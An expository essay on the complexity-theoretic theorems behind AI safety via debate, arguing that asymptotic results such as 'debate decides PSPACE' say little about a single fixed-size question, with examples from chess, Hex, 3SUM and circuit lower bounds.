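# What asymptotic debate theorems say about a single question of fixed size

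## Debate theorems and what "asymptotic" means

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot judge well unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, usually a human, who picks the winner. Developers would train the debaters to win, in the hope that telling the truth is the winning strategy. The judge could then reward the right answer even if they could never have found it alone.

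*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method and supported it with a theorem from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or other resources computations need. According to the theorem, a judge with modest computing power who listens to two very strong debaters can settle questions far too hard for the judge alone. Other researchers have since proved variants under more realistic assumptions. The main results are nearly all asymptotic, meaning they describe how the required resources grow as questions get larger without limit. But someone overseeing an AI system has a particular question of a fixed size.

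### The debate game

Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit, before the judge looks at the whole exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater gains whatever the other loses.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge would at first side with Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

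Many points never come up in the debate, such as how the beaches compare, that it is February, or that Hawaii is an option. Irving and colleagues describe all the possible points and counterpoints as a tree, with a single debate following one path down it. The full reason for an answer is the whole tree, which may be far too large to show to anyone. But if both players are strong, one path is evidence about the rest of the tree, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is probably better by watching them play one game.

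All of this depends on the 2018 paper's central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper treats whether that claim holds in a particular setting as an empirical question.

### Problem families, size and growth

Complexity theorists use "problem" to mean an infinite set of questions of the same kind, such as whether x is prime for every whole number x, rather than a single question, such as whether 91 is prime. "Problem family" is a clearer name for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the standard conventions. A family is the set of inputs for which the answer is yes, and every input has a size n, typically the number of symbols needed to write it. For whole numbers, n is the number of binary digits, so 91 has size 7. A number of size 60 can exceed the age of the universe in seconds, so even small sizes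 can include very large numbers.

The running time of a program at size n is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of that size. Growth is polynomial if some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵, bounds the running time, and exponential if the running time behaves like 2ⁿ. At n = 100, a program that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰, or some 40 trillion years on a computer that does a billion steps a second.

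Theorists usually call polynomial programs efficient and exponential ones inefficient. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that this line is convenient because it hardly moves when the details of the machine or the encoding change, and because a polynomial program that calls another polynomial program as a subroutine remains polynomial. Aaronson also raises the objection that a program taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential and one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, yet in practice anyone would prefer the exponential one. The exponential program takes fewer steps until n reaches roughly 31 trillion, by which point either program needs a number of steps more than 130,000 digits long. Aaronson replies that polynomial has matched "efficient in practice" often enough for theorists to be comfortable equating the two. That is a fair reply,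 but it rests on past experience, so somebody with one program and one input still has to look at the actual numbers.

Big-O notation is the usual shorthand for how a function grows. A function g(n) is O(f(n)) if there are two fixed numbers, c and n₀, such that g(n) is less than c · f(n) for every n from n₀ upwards. So 5n² + 300 is O(n²), and so is 10⁵⁰ · n². The factor c is called the hidden constant. The notation doesn't specify how large c or n₀ is, and the definition puts no limit on g(n) below n₀. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy correctly gives n³/1000 as an example of a function that is *not* O(n²), but n³/1000 is smaller than n² at every size below 1,000.

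With these terms in place, the three complexity classes that matter most for debate are easy to define.

- P contains the families that some program decides in polynomial time. Testing whether a number is prime is in P.
- NP contains the families in which every "yes" comes with a proof of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time, however hard the proof is to find. A completed Sudoku grid is such a proof: checking it is quick, and finding it may not be.
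- PSPACE contains the families that a program can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, with no separate limit on time.

PSPACE is very large because a program can reuse its memory. To find out whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of turns, a program can try every line of play one at a time, storing only the current one. This may take exponential time but needs little memory. Everything in P is in NP, and everything in NP is in PSPACE. Almost all theorists believe that the three classes differ, although nobody has proved even that P is smaller than PSPACE.

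### The theorem and why it holds

For the theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that reads the question and the debaters' statements, runs in polynomial time, and outputs one bit. The debaters may use unlimited computing power. The theorem is that for any family L in PSPACE, there is such an H for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many moves, gives the right answer to every question in L. H can be chosen to suit L, but the same H must work for inputs of every size.

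It helps to add one debater at a time. A judge who works alone computes H(q) for a question q, and can decide the families in P. Now let Alice supply a statement x. The answer is yes if there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1, which is the definition of NP. Let Bob reply with a statement y, and Alice wins only if

there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

A longer debate produces a longer chain, in which there is a move for Alice such that for every reply by Bob there is a further move for Alice, and so on. Each fixed length corresponds to a level of the polynomial hierarchy. When the number of moves can grow polynomially with n, the class is PSPACE.

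The published proof is two sentences long because a textbook theorem supplies the main step, that every family in PSPACE can take the form of such a chain. An example from Irving and colleagues, counting the primes up to 2ⁿ, shows the idea behind it. Testing one number is quick, but there are exponentially many to test. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, Bob again picks a part with a wrong count, and they continue until a single number remains. The judge tests that number for primality and otherwise does nothing harder than addition and subtraction.

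The same halving works for any program that runs in polynomial memory. Such a program can pass through at most exponentially many memory states before it repeats one and loops forever, so if it stops, it does so within some 2ᵏ steps, where k grows only polynomially with n. Suppose Alice claims that the program ends in "yes". She writes down the complete contents of its memory at the halfway point, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after k rounds only a single step is left, which the judge can check. If the program does end in "yes", Alice can win by giving the true midpoint every time. If it does not, at least one of the halves contains an error whatever midpoint she writes down, and Bob wins by always choosing a half with an error.

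Debates of polynomial length with polynomial-time judges also cannot decide any problem outside PSPACE. A program can compute the result of optimal play by going through all possible debates one at a time, and because each debate is only polynomially long, this needs only polynomial memory. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) restates the usual summary that such debates decide exactly PSPACE. It also gives the condition under which each debater can force a win. One condition is the logical negation of the other, so on every input exactly one debater has a winning strategy. In a correctly designed protocol, that is the debater who defends the true answer.

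The mathematics is older than the debate proposal. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines, abstract computers whose steps switch between "there is" and "for every". Irving and colleagues then interpreted the two quantifiers as two AI systems in training, with a supervisor in place of the final check.

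### An analogy, on its authors' own account

Irving and colleagues write that the complexity arguments "are analogies only" and that they do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They draw a narrower conclusion from the theorem: in principle, debate could be limited only by the strength of the AI systems and the ability to train them, not by the supervisor's weakness. They leave it to experiments to determine whether human judges are good enough and whether training gets anywhere near optimal play.

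Later authors have questioned both idealisations. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power too strong. The debater in the prime-counting example has to know exact counts over exponentially large ranges, and no physical system will have those counts just because the game rewards it for having them.

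Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object on different grounds. They argue that debate is meant to be a training method, but most of the theory analyses only the finished game, with a judge whose behaviour the debaters already know. Training may not find a winning strategy even if one exists. They construct cases in which debaters can learn the right answers after a constant number of mistakes if they cooperate, but can never learn them by playing against each other. They also doubt that PSPACE is the right standard. A superhuman AI system is still a physical computer, and is unlikely to solve the worst cases of even NP-hard families (those at least as hard as everything in NP). Its advantage over people probably lies in what it has learned about the inputs that actually occur.

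This last point seems right, and it matters for anyone with a single question, because a worst-case class is a poor description of a question that arises in practice. The theorem still holds for the game it describes.

### Human judgment as a black box

The judge in the 2018 theorem is a program whose code anyone can read, but there is no such code for a human's judgment of whether a contract clause is fair. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore models human judgment as an oracle, a standard device in complexity theory. A program can ask an oracle a yes-or-no question and get the answer in a single step, but it can't see how the answer was reached. The program represents a set of instructions in ordinary language, and each call to the oracle represents one small question to a person.

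Their example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to search the literature, throw out studies with clear methodological flaws, and run a statistical analysis on the rest. This plan is the program, and "Does this study have a clear methodological flaw?" is an oracle query. One debater carries out the plan and records every step, and the other objects where it sees a mistake. Only the disputed judgment goes to human raters.

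The debaters and the judge can all query the oracle. When a debater queries it, the AI system predicts what a human would say, based on what it learned in training, but when the judge queries it, a person has to answer. Only the judge's queries therefore take human time, and later theorems are designed to keep their number small.

The black box is also why debate needs two debaters. In 1992 Shamir proved that a polynomial-time checker can verify any PSPACE computation by questioning a single powerful prover, with nobody arguing the other side. If that worked for human judgment, the second AI system would be unnecessary. But Shamir's method converts the precise definition of the computation into algebra, and as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out, the theorem is false once the computation may call a black box. The halving argument still works because it narrows the dispute to one step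 without looking inside the computation. If that step is a call to the black box, the judge makes the same call and compares the answers.

The model is still a simplification. A query counts as one step, whether the person answering needs ten seconds or a week. The 2023 paper lets the oracle answer at random with fixed probabilities, so that raters may disagree, but lists as an open problem what happens when the oracle is wrong on some queries. Li and colleagues observe that all earlier theory of debate shares the black-box assumption. They prove a lower bound on the number of queries under that assumption and conclude that theorists will have to relax it to make further progress.

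### What big-O leaves out

A recent result about 3SUM, an unrelated family of problems, shows how far an asymptotic statement can be from a practical one. The task is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, moves two pointers inward from the ends to look for a pair that cancels it. Each of the n passes takes about n steps, so the method is O(n²). For decades nobody lowered the exponent, and many theorists came to assume that nobody could. They used that assumption, the 3SUM hypothesis, as evidence that many other problems were hard too.

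*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM conjecture with an algorithm that runs in O(n^1.9992) time. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. This is a major result for theory because it removes the support for many other conjectures and speeds up many related problems.

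Suppose a list has a billion numbers and the hidden constants of both methods are one. The textbook method needs 10¹⁸ steps. The new one needs 10¹⁸ divided by n^0.0008, and for n = 10⁹ that divisor is 10^0.0072, or about 1.017, so the new method saves less than two percent of the steps.

The constants are also not equal to one. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe those in their algorithms as "enormous" and the algorithms as potentially impractical in their current form. Even if the new method's constant were only twice the old one's, the two methods would break even where n^0.0008 equals 2. That happens at n = 2¹²⁵⁰, or about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

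Exponents can improve. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026), which gives a much shorter algorithm for whole numbers, mentions several improvements that came within days of the first announcement. For illustration, if the exponent fell to 1.95, the saving at a billion numbers, with constants again set to one, would be a factor of about 2.8. At an exponent of 1.9, it would be about 7.9. Whether such an algorithm beat the textbook method on a real machine would still depend on the constants, which cannot be read from the exponent.

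Theorists use the same notation to describe the resources a debate protocol needs. If a protocol needs O(1) human judgments, the number of judgments does not grow with the size of the question, but it could be three or three million.

Anyone relying on a debate theorem therefore needs to know two things. The first is what the theorem implies about the single question under debate, since complexity classes sort infinite families of questions and any one question belongs trivially to every class. The second is whether the rounds, human judgments and computation that the protocol requires are feasible at that question's size.

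## Why a single question belongs to every complexity class

A program that prints "no" and stops, whatever its input, correctly answers the question "Is 91 prime?" (91 is 7 times 13). Every yes-or-no question has a correct program this short, even if nobody knows the answer. Each such question, taken by itself, therefore belongs to P, NP, PSPACE and every larger class, so we learn nothing about a particular question from the fact that it is in PSPACE.

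### The argument in steps

1. A complexity class is a set of problem families. A family belongs to the class if some program answers all of its questions correctly within the class's limit on how resources may grow.
2. To ask which classes a single question belongs to, one has to treat it as a family with one member.
3. The question has a right answer, either "yes" or "no".
4. One program prints "yes" whatever its input, and another prints "no". One of the two is correct.
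5. Both programs run in constant time, and every class from P upwards permits constant time.

So the question belongs to every class from P upwards.

Strictly, a family is the set of its "yes" inputs, so a program that decides this one question should also print "no" for every other string of symbols. If the right answer is "yes", the program can store a copy of the question and compare the input with it, symbol by symbol. This takes at most one more step than the number of symbols in the question, which is again a constant. If the right answer is "no", the program can print "no" for every input.

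Step 3 fails if the question has no right answer. For example, "Is this contract clause fair?" may have no answer until someone specifies whose judgment counts. The debate theorems don't cover such questions either, because they concern whether the debater who defends the right answer can win.

### Lookup tables

The same reasoning covers any finite set of questions. For k questions there are 2ᵏ possible lists of answers, and one of them is entirely correct. A program that stores the correct list as a lookup table only has to find the right entry.

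There are 2,097,151 possible questions of 20 bits or fewer, and a table with one bit for each takes up about a quarter of a megabyte. A table for questions of up to 1,000 characters, at eight bits a character, would have about 10²⁴⁰⁸ entries, and nobody could ever build it. Complexity theory treats the two tables alike. A program can find an entry by following the input bit by bit through a branching tree, which takes about 20 steps in the small table and 8,000 in the large one, and both numbers are constants. The program's length doesn't count towards its running time.

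Changing the answers to finitely many questions therefore never moves a family into or out of P, NP or PSPACE. So we can't infer anything from a family's class about its questions below any particular size, however large. If a billion people each put 100 questions a day to AI systems for a century, they would ask fewer than 4 × 10¹⁵ questions, so a finite lookup table would cover everything an overseer would ever have to judge.

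A family is *hard* for a class if a polynomial-time program can translate any question, from any family in the class, into a question of this family with the same answer. A hard family is *complete* for the class if it also belongs to the class. Every finite family belongs to NP, but none is NP-hard unless P equals NP. If one were, one could answer any question from any family in NP in polynomial time by translating it and looking up the answer. The computer scientist David Eppstein warns in an online catalogue, *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*, that NP-completeness does not apply to one puzzle, one game position, or any finite collection of them.

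### Chess on one board and on every board

Chess is a hard game, but "Can White force a win from the starting position?" is a single yes-or-no question, so either the one-line program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" answers it correctly.

The same goes for every other position on the standard board. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 13⁶⁴ arrangements, or about 2 × 10⁷¹. Recording whose turn it is and which special moves are still available multiplies this by a few hundred. Most of these arrangements could never occur in a game, but even the full count is finite, so a lookup table decides standard chess in constant time.

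In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on n by n boards, taken over every n, is complete for EXPTIME, the class of families of questions that a program can decide in exponential time (2 raised to some polynomial in n). An input is a position on a board of any size, and the question is whether White can force a win. Some families in EXPTIME have been proved to have no polynomial-time program, so n by n chess has none either. This result doesn't depend on an unproved belief such as P being different from NP. Standard 8 by 8 chess is provably not EXPTIME-complete, because if it were, its lookup table would put all of EXPTIME inside P, which is impossible.

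The class of n by n chess also depends on the rule that ends long games in a draw. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein left it out, so on a large board a game could run for exponentially many moves. Under the usual rule, a player may claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves in a row with no capture and no pawn move. On the standard board, sixteen pawns can make at most six moves each and at most thirty pieces can be captured, which allows at most 126 captures and pawn moves. If the players claim draws as soon as they can, no game exceeds 127 × 50, or 6,350, moves by each side.

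A similar rule on an n by n board keeps the number of moves polynomial in n, which puts the family in PSPACE. Storer proved in 1983 that deciding whether White can force mate within a polynomial number of moves is PSPACE-complete. So the general game is EXPTIME-complete without a move limit and in PSPACE with one, but an ordinary board has the same 64 squares in both cases.

### An exchange about alignment proposals

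AI safety researchers argued about the same gap between families and single questions in July 2020. Evan Hubinger had published *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which extends the method of Irving and colleagues to other proposals for training AI systems that people cannot fully check. Hubinger assumes that the human can reliably solve any problem in P and nothing beyond it, and that the AI models have unlimited strength. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every family in the class, the human has a strategy under which any optimally trained model gives the right answers. Imitating the human accesses P, and debate accesses PSPACE. Under "market making", one model predicts what the human will conclude and another looks for arguments that change the prediction. Hubinger showed that this accesses EXPTIME, and that some variants access every family a program can decide. These results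 are lower bounds, so a proposal may access a larger class than the one given here.

One commenter drew a worrying conclusion. People cannot build physical machines that solve problems outside P. Debate and its relatives, at their theoretical optimum, solve problems outside P. So nobody can build a machine that plays optimally, and since the safety arguments are about optimal play, they don't establish that any real system is safe. (Another commenter pointed out that this takes for granted that P is smaller than PSPACE, which nobody has proved.)

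A third participant questioned whether humans can solve all of P. This participant can solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, although satisfiability is NP-complete, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. The participant argued that a complexity class limits how fast resource use may grow with input size, whereas people are limited by the resources they have.

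A satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes every clause in a list true, where a clause is a condition such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". Suppose each clause mentions three different variables. A random choice then violates each clause with probability 1/8, so with seven clauses it violates 7/8 of a clause on average. Because this average is below one, some choice must violate none. The answer is therefore "yes" for every such problem with seven clauses or fewer, and no search is needed. By contrast, multiplying a trillion numbers at one multiplication a second would take more than 31,000 years, even ignoring how long the running product becomes.

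The commenter added, correctly, that satisfiability with fewer than ten clauses is "technically in P". This supports the distinction, because limiting the size changed the complexity class without changing any of the questions.

Another participant described a program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's last theorem. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to find a proof, but a program that already contains it runs in constant time. A problem is in P if a suitable program exists, even if nobody knows how to find that program.

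These replies undermine the worrying argument as stated, because its opening premise fails at any fixed size. A physical machine only receives inputs up to some largest size, and the family of those inputs is in P. The worry still holds if it is restated in terms of resources. Optimal play on a particular question may need more steps than any computer will ever perform, and in that case the safety argument describes a machine that nobody can build. Hubinger accepted part of this in the comments, agreeing that results about optimal models don't necessarily carry over to real ones and that researchers would need guarantees that hold for models that aren't optimal. But whether optimal play is feasible depends on the number of steps at the size in question, which the complexity class doesn't give.

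### Knowing which program is right

A natural objection is that somebody still has to choose between the two one-line programs. One of the programs "print yes" and "print no" correctly answers "Does P equal NP?" in constant time, but knowing this doesn't help anyone work out which one it is.

The complaint is correct, but a single question still has no informative class. The definition of a class requires only that a correct program exists. This is hard to satisfy for an infinite family of questions, because a finite program can't store infinitely many answers and has to exploit some structure that the questions share. With one question, or finitely many, a program can simply store the answers, so the requirement is always met.

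One could try to repair the definition by asking how much work it takes to find the right program or to prove that it is right. That makes sense for a single question, and theorists have formal measures for single instances, but those measures are not complexity classes.

The argument also doesn't imply that every fixed question is easy in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* give an extreme example, the Ackermann function, which takes two whole numbers and returns a third. Its value at (4, 1) is 65,533. At (4, 2) it is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3, which has almost 20,000 digits. At (4, 3) the number of digits is itself a number almost 20,000 digits long. A program that prints the value at (4, 3) runs in constant time in the mathematical sense, since it always takes the same number of steps, but no physical machine could complete that many. Small questions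 can therefore be far too hard to answer in practice, and their complexity class doesn't show it.

### One question, many families

Any question belongs to many families, often with very different complexity classes. Calling a question "PSPACE-hard" is therefore ambiguous, even if the speaker has in mind some larger family to which it naturally belongs and not a family containing only that question.

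In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Consider the question "Can the first player force a win on an empty 11 by 11 board?" It belongs to the family of questions about whether the player to move can force a win, which covers every position on every size of board. Eppstein's catalogue lists that family as PSPACE-complete. The question also belongs to a family that covers only the empty boards, one of each size. The answer is yes for every empty board, so a program that just prints "yes" decides this whole infinite family.

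An argument called strategy stealing proves that the first player has a winning strategy on every empty Hex board, although it doesn't provide the strategy. Hex cannot end in a draw, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. Suppose it were the second player. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow that strategy as if going second, again placing a stone anywhere whenever the strategy called for a cell already occupied. An extra stone never hurts its owner, so both players would win, which is impossible.

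Questions about AI systems' work have the same ambiguity. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether any message of up to 1,000 characters can make a certain program reveal a password. The program is a million characters long and shuts itself off after a million steps. The question fits at least three families:

- If the family contains all programs, with no limit on running time, no program can decide it at all. The reason is the same one that makes it impossible to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever halt.
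- If every program in the family has a shut-off, and both the number of steps and the length of the message are at most polynomial in the size of the question, the family is NP-complete. A message that reveals the password is a proof that anyone can check quickly.
- If the family contains only programs of up to a million characters, with this limit on messages and this shut-off, it is finite, and a lookup table decides it in constant time.

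The overseer's question has the same wording and the same answer in each case, and takes the same effort to settle. "Undecidable", "NP-complete" and "constant time" describe the set of questions that someone has chosen to group it with.

A family of questions is more informative if its members resemble the original question in the ways that make it hard, and if methods that work on one member tend to work on the rest. Judging this takes knowledge of the subject matter, which complexity theory doesn't supply. Saying that a question is "in PSPACE" or "PSPACE-hard" is incomplete unless the family is named.

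### Growth rates as evidence about practice

The best reason to care about complexity classes at a fixed size is that they have often been a good guide to what computers can do. Under the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, the families of questions that people can feasibly solve are those in P. Aaronson defends this equation of "polynomial" with "efficient" from past experience. Critics object that the thesis leaves out constant factors, the size of the exponent, and the size of the inputs people actually have. If it is still a reliable rule of thumb, the class of a well-chosen family should be some evidence about its individual members.

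Fraenkel (2006) made an inference of this kind in *Nim is Easy, Chess is Hard*, 25 years after the theorem about n by n chess. The paper uses the game of nim to refute the popular explanation that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves. In nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Sixty heaps of up to 15 objects have 16⁶⁰ possible positions, or about 1.8 × 10⁷², which is more than the 13⁶⁴ arrangements of a chessboard.

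Yet nim has a simple winning rule. A player writes each heap's size in binary and wins by always leaving an even number of heaps with a 1 in each place. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle place has an odd number of 1s, so the winning move is to take two objects from the heap of 3.

Fraenkel argues that chess is unlikely to have an equally simple rule that nobody has noticed, mainly because n by n chess is EXPTIME-complete. Eppstein is a little more cautious, saying that the hardness of the general game gives "some justification" for believing that the original is hard "in some less well-defined sense".

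The strength of this inference depends on the kind of rule. The rule for nim works for any number of heaps of any size. If chess had a rule like that, it would presumably carry over to larger boards, and the theorem excludes any such rule that a program could apply in polynomial time. The theorem does not rule out a shortcut that depends on the board having 64 squares. Hardness proofs for games also tend to rely on special positions that encode some other problem, and these may be nothing like the positions players reach. Eppstein quotes *Winning Ways for your Mathematical Plays*, a 1982 book by Berlekamp, Conway and Guy, which calls such hard positions "degenerate" and holds that the asymptotic result "says little about the difficulties of calculating good strategies."

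Checkers shows that a hard general game can have a solvable standard version. On n by n boards, checkers is EXPTIME-complete, like chess. The 8 by 8 game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved by computer that perfect play from the start ends in a draw.

Other hard families contain large questions that people solve routinely. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* collects examples to rebut the claim that complexity theory will keep AI systems from far outperforming people. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and its yes-or-no version is NP-complete. Computers have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities, which allow more than 10³⁸⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible routes. By 2007, programs had found a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible.

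Branwen explains that hardness theorems typically concern general methods that give exact answers in the worst case, and that someone with a practical aim can often give up one of those requirements. Computers can outplay every human at chess and Go without playing perfectly, and most users of a chess program don't need perfect play.

Growth rates still constrain what is possible. A commenter under an essay on the forum LessWrong, *Many common problems are NP hard and why that matters for AI*, mostly agrees with Branwen but maintains that complexity provides a "soft limit in some circumstances". Suppose, for example, that the best method for some family needs 2ⁿ steps, with the hidden constant set to one, and a computer does 10¹⁸ steps a second. In a year it can handle questions up to size 84, and a computer a thousand times faster can handle questions up to size 94. The growth rate therefore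 puts a question of size 200 far out of reach of both, but it hardly matters for a question of size 40, which the first computer can answer in about a millionth of a second.

The Cobham–Edmonds thesis is useful as a starting estimate. If all we know about a question is that it comes from a family with a fast, widely used algorithm, it is reasonable to expect that a computer can answer it. But growth rates mainly describe how the number of steps changes with size, and they don't determine the number at any one size. Once someone has counted the steps for a particular question, knowing its complexity class doesn't improve the estimate.

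### Using classes to argue for or against debate

Debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, but the fact that a single question is in PSPACE therefore doesn't show that debate can settle it. "Did Julius Caesar have type A blood?" is in PSPACE, like every other yes-or-no question. Unless some physical evidence has survived, no debater could find out the answer, however much computing power it had, and no judge could tell a true claim about it from a false one.

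The theorem of Irving and colleagues still holds for this question. It requires only that each family of questions have some suitable judge program H. For a family with one member, H can have the right answer written into it and output the winner without reading the debate, so the debate contributes nothing. Anything useful that the theorem implies about a single question has to come from the particular game constructed in its proof, in which the judge does not need to be given the answer beforehand.

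A critic of unaided human oversight also cannot show that a question is beyond any person working alone by calling it PSPACE-hard. No finite set of questions is PSPACE-hard unless P equals PSPACE, and a hard family always contains easy members. Deciding who can win from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete, yet a child can learn to win on a three by three board by starting in the centre. Meanwhile, the product of a trillion numbers is in P, but no person could compute it. If debate can help a human judge, it may well be on questions like this product, where each step is easy but there are far too many of them.

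Accessing a larger complexity class doesn't make a proposal better for a single question. On Hubinger's list, market making accesses EXPTIME and debate accesses PSPACE, but any single question, or the finite set of all questions anyone will ever ask, belongs to both classes. To choose between the two methods, an overseer would need to know how many steps and human judgments each one takes, and how strong its models must be, for a question of the size the overseer actually has.

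## Measures of difficulty that apply at a fixed size

Complexity theorists and cryptographers sometimes need to reason about one finite object, such as a particular cipher, and they have developed measures of difficulty for such cases. Each measure has to deal with the stored answer, a program that is right only because the answer is written into it.

### Counting gates

A lookup table answers any finite set of questions quickly, so running time alone can't measure how hard a finite problem is. *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic* (Stockmeyer and Meyer, 2002) therefore accounts for the machine's size by counting its gates.

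A gate takes two bits and returns one, for example 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A circuit is a network of gates that takes an n-bit question and outputs one bit, "yes" or "no". A function on n bits assigns an answer to each of the 2ⁿ possible questions, and its circuit complexity is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that answers all of them correctly. This is an exact number for each n, so it has no hidden constant.

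Every function on n bits has a circuit, because one can build its lookup table out of gates. But for questions of 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of text, the table has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ rows, which is about 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰. Some functions need far fewer gates than that. For example, a circuit can check whether a 10,000-bit string has an odd number of 1s with 9,999 gates, by combining a running result with one new bit at a time.

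Claude Shannon showed in 1949, by counting circuits, that such functions are rare. In a circuit with n input bits and t gates, each gate is one of 16 kinds and takes each of its two inputs from an input bit or a gate, so there are at most 16 × (n + t)² choices per gate. With n = 20 and t = 30,000, there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹³⁰⁰⁰ circuits. But there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ functions on 20 bits, so nearly all of them need more than 30,000 gates. For large n, the hardest functions need about 2ⁿ/n gates, or about 10³⁰⁰⁶ for n = 10,000.

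Shannon's argument doesn't identify a particular hard function. Finding a natural problem that provably needs a huge circuit, at a size people might encounter, is much more difficult.

### A lower bound for sentences of 610 symbols

Stockmeyer and Meyer found an example in logic. Their problem is to decide whether sentences about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers are true, such as "for every finite set there is a number outside it." The language is a slightly enriched version of a theory called WS1S, and a program with enough time can decide any sentence in it. The language has 63 symbols, so each symbol takes six bits and a sentence of 610 symbols takes 3,660 bits.

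Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that any circuit that decides every sentence of up to 610 symbols has more than 10¹²⁵ gates. They estimate that the known universe could hold at most 10¹²⁵ protons, even if tightly packed. The result first appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 doctoral thesis. The 2002 paper adds that a circuit needs more than 10¹²⁵ gates for sentences of 614 symbols even if it can use random bits and may err on each sentence with probability up to one third.

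The proof is a mathematical version of the Berry paradox, which concerns the phrase "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables". But the phrase names that integer in eighteen syllables. Stockmeyer and Meyer use functions instead of integers and gates instead of syllables.

By a counting argument like Shannon's, some functions on 430 bits cannot be computed by any circuit of 2⁴²⁰ gates when all the gates are of a single kind, copies of which can be combined to replace any other gate. Let f be the first such function in a fixed order. Replacing an arbitrary gate takes at most five gates of the single kind, so f needs more than 2⁴²⁰/5 gates of any kind.

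For each 430-bit string x, there is a sentence of 610 symbols that is true exactly when f(x) = 1. The sentence can be this short because it describes f only as the first function without a small circuit, rather than listing its values.

Suppose some circuit decides all sentences of 610 symbols. If a second circuit turns x into the sentence about x and feeds that sentence to the first, the two together compute f, so they have more than 2⁴²⁰/5 gates in total. The translating circuit needs fewer than 2³⁸ gates, so the circuit that decides the sentences must have more than 2⁴¹⁷, or about 3 × 10¹²⁵.

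Stockmeyer and Meyer could prove a bound at one fixed size because they wrote the sentence out and counted its symbols. About 459 symbols are there whatever the length of x. Another 129 or so are used to write x in decimal, and 22 come from the extra digits in constants such as 430. Adding ten bits to x adds only about three symbols to the sentence but makes the bound about a thousand times larger. They believe similar calculations would work for most published exponential lower bounds.

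The method needs a language expressive enough to describe enormous circuits in a few hundred symbols, and problems in NP don't seem to be that expressive. In 2002 the best lower bounds for any problem in NP were about 3n gates, which is only 30,000 gates for a 10,000-bit input.

The theorem also concerns circuits that get *every* sentence right. If a circuit is wrong about a few sentences, adding a table of those sentences corrects it and takes about 3,660 gates per sentence. So even a circuit that is wrong about 10¹²¹ sentences needs at least 10¹²⁴ gates. But there are about 10¹⁰⁹⁷ strings of 610 symbols, so a much smaller circuit might still be right about all but a tiny fraction of the sentences. Stockmeyer and Meyer call the question of how many sentences are hard "interesting, important, and wide open."

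Circuit complexity applies at a fixed size, but it measures the difficulty of all the questions of that size together. For any single question, a circuit with one gate that always outputs the right bit is enough.

### Instance complexity

Ko, Orponen and colleagues (1991), in *Instance Complexity*, defined a measure for one question at a time. They let programs answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". Given a family of questions and a time limit, the instance complexity of a question x is the length of the shortest program that

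- answers x correctly,
- answers every other question either correctly or with "don't know", and
- always stays within the time limit, which may depend on the length of the input.

For the question "Is 91 prime?", the program that always prints "no" doesn't qualify, because it is right about 91 but wrong about 7. A program that prints "no" for 91 and "don't know" for everything else qualifies, but it has to contain the number 91. Storing the answer to a question therefore takes about as many bits as describing the question.

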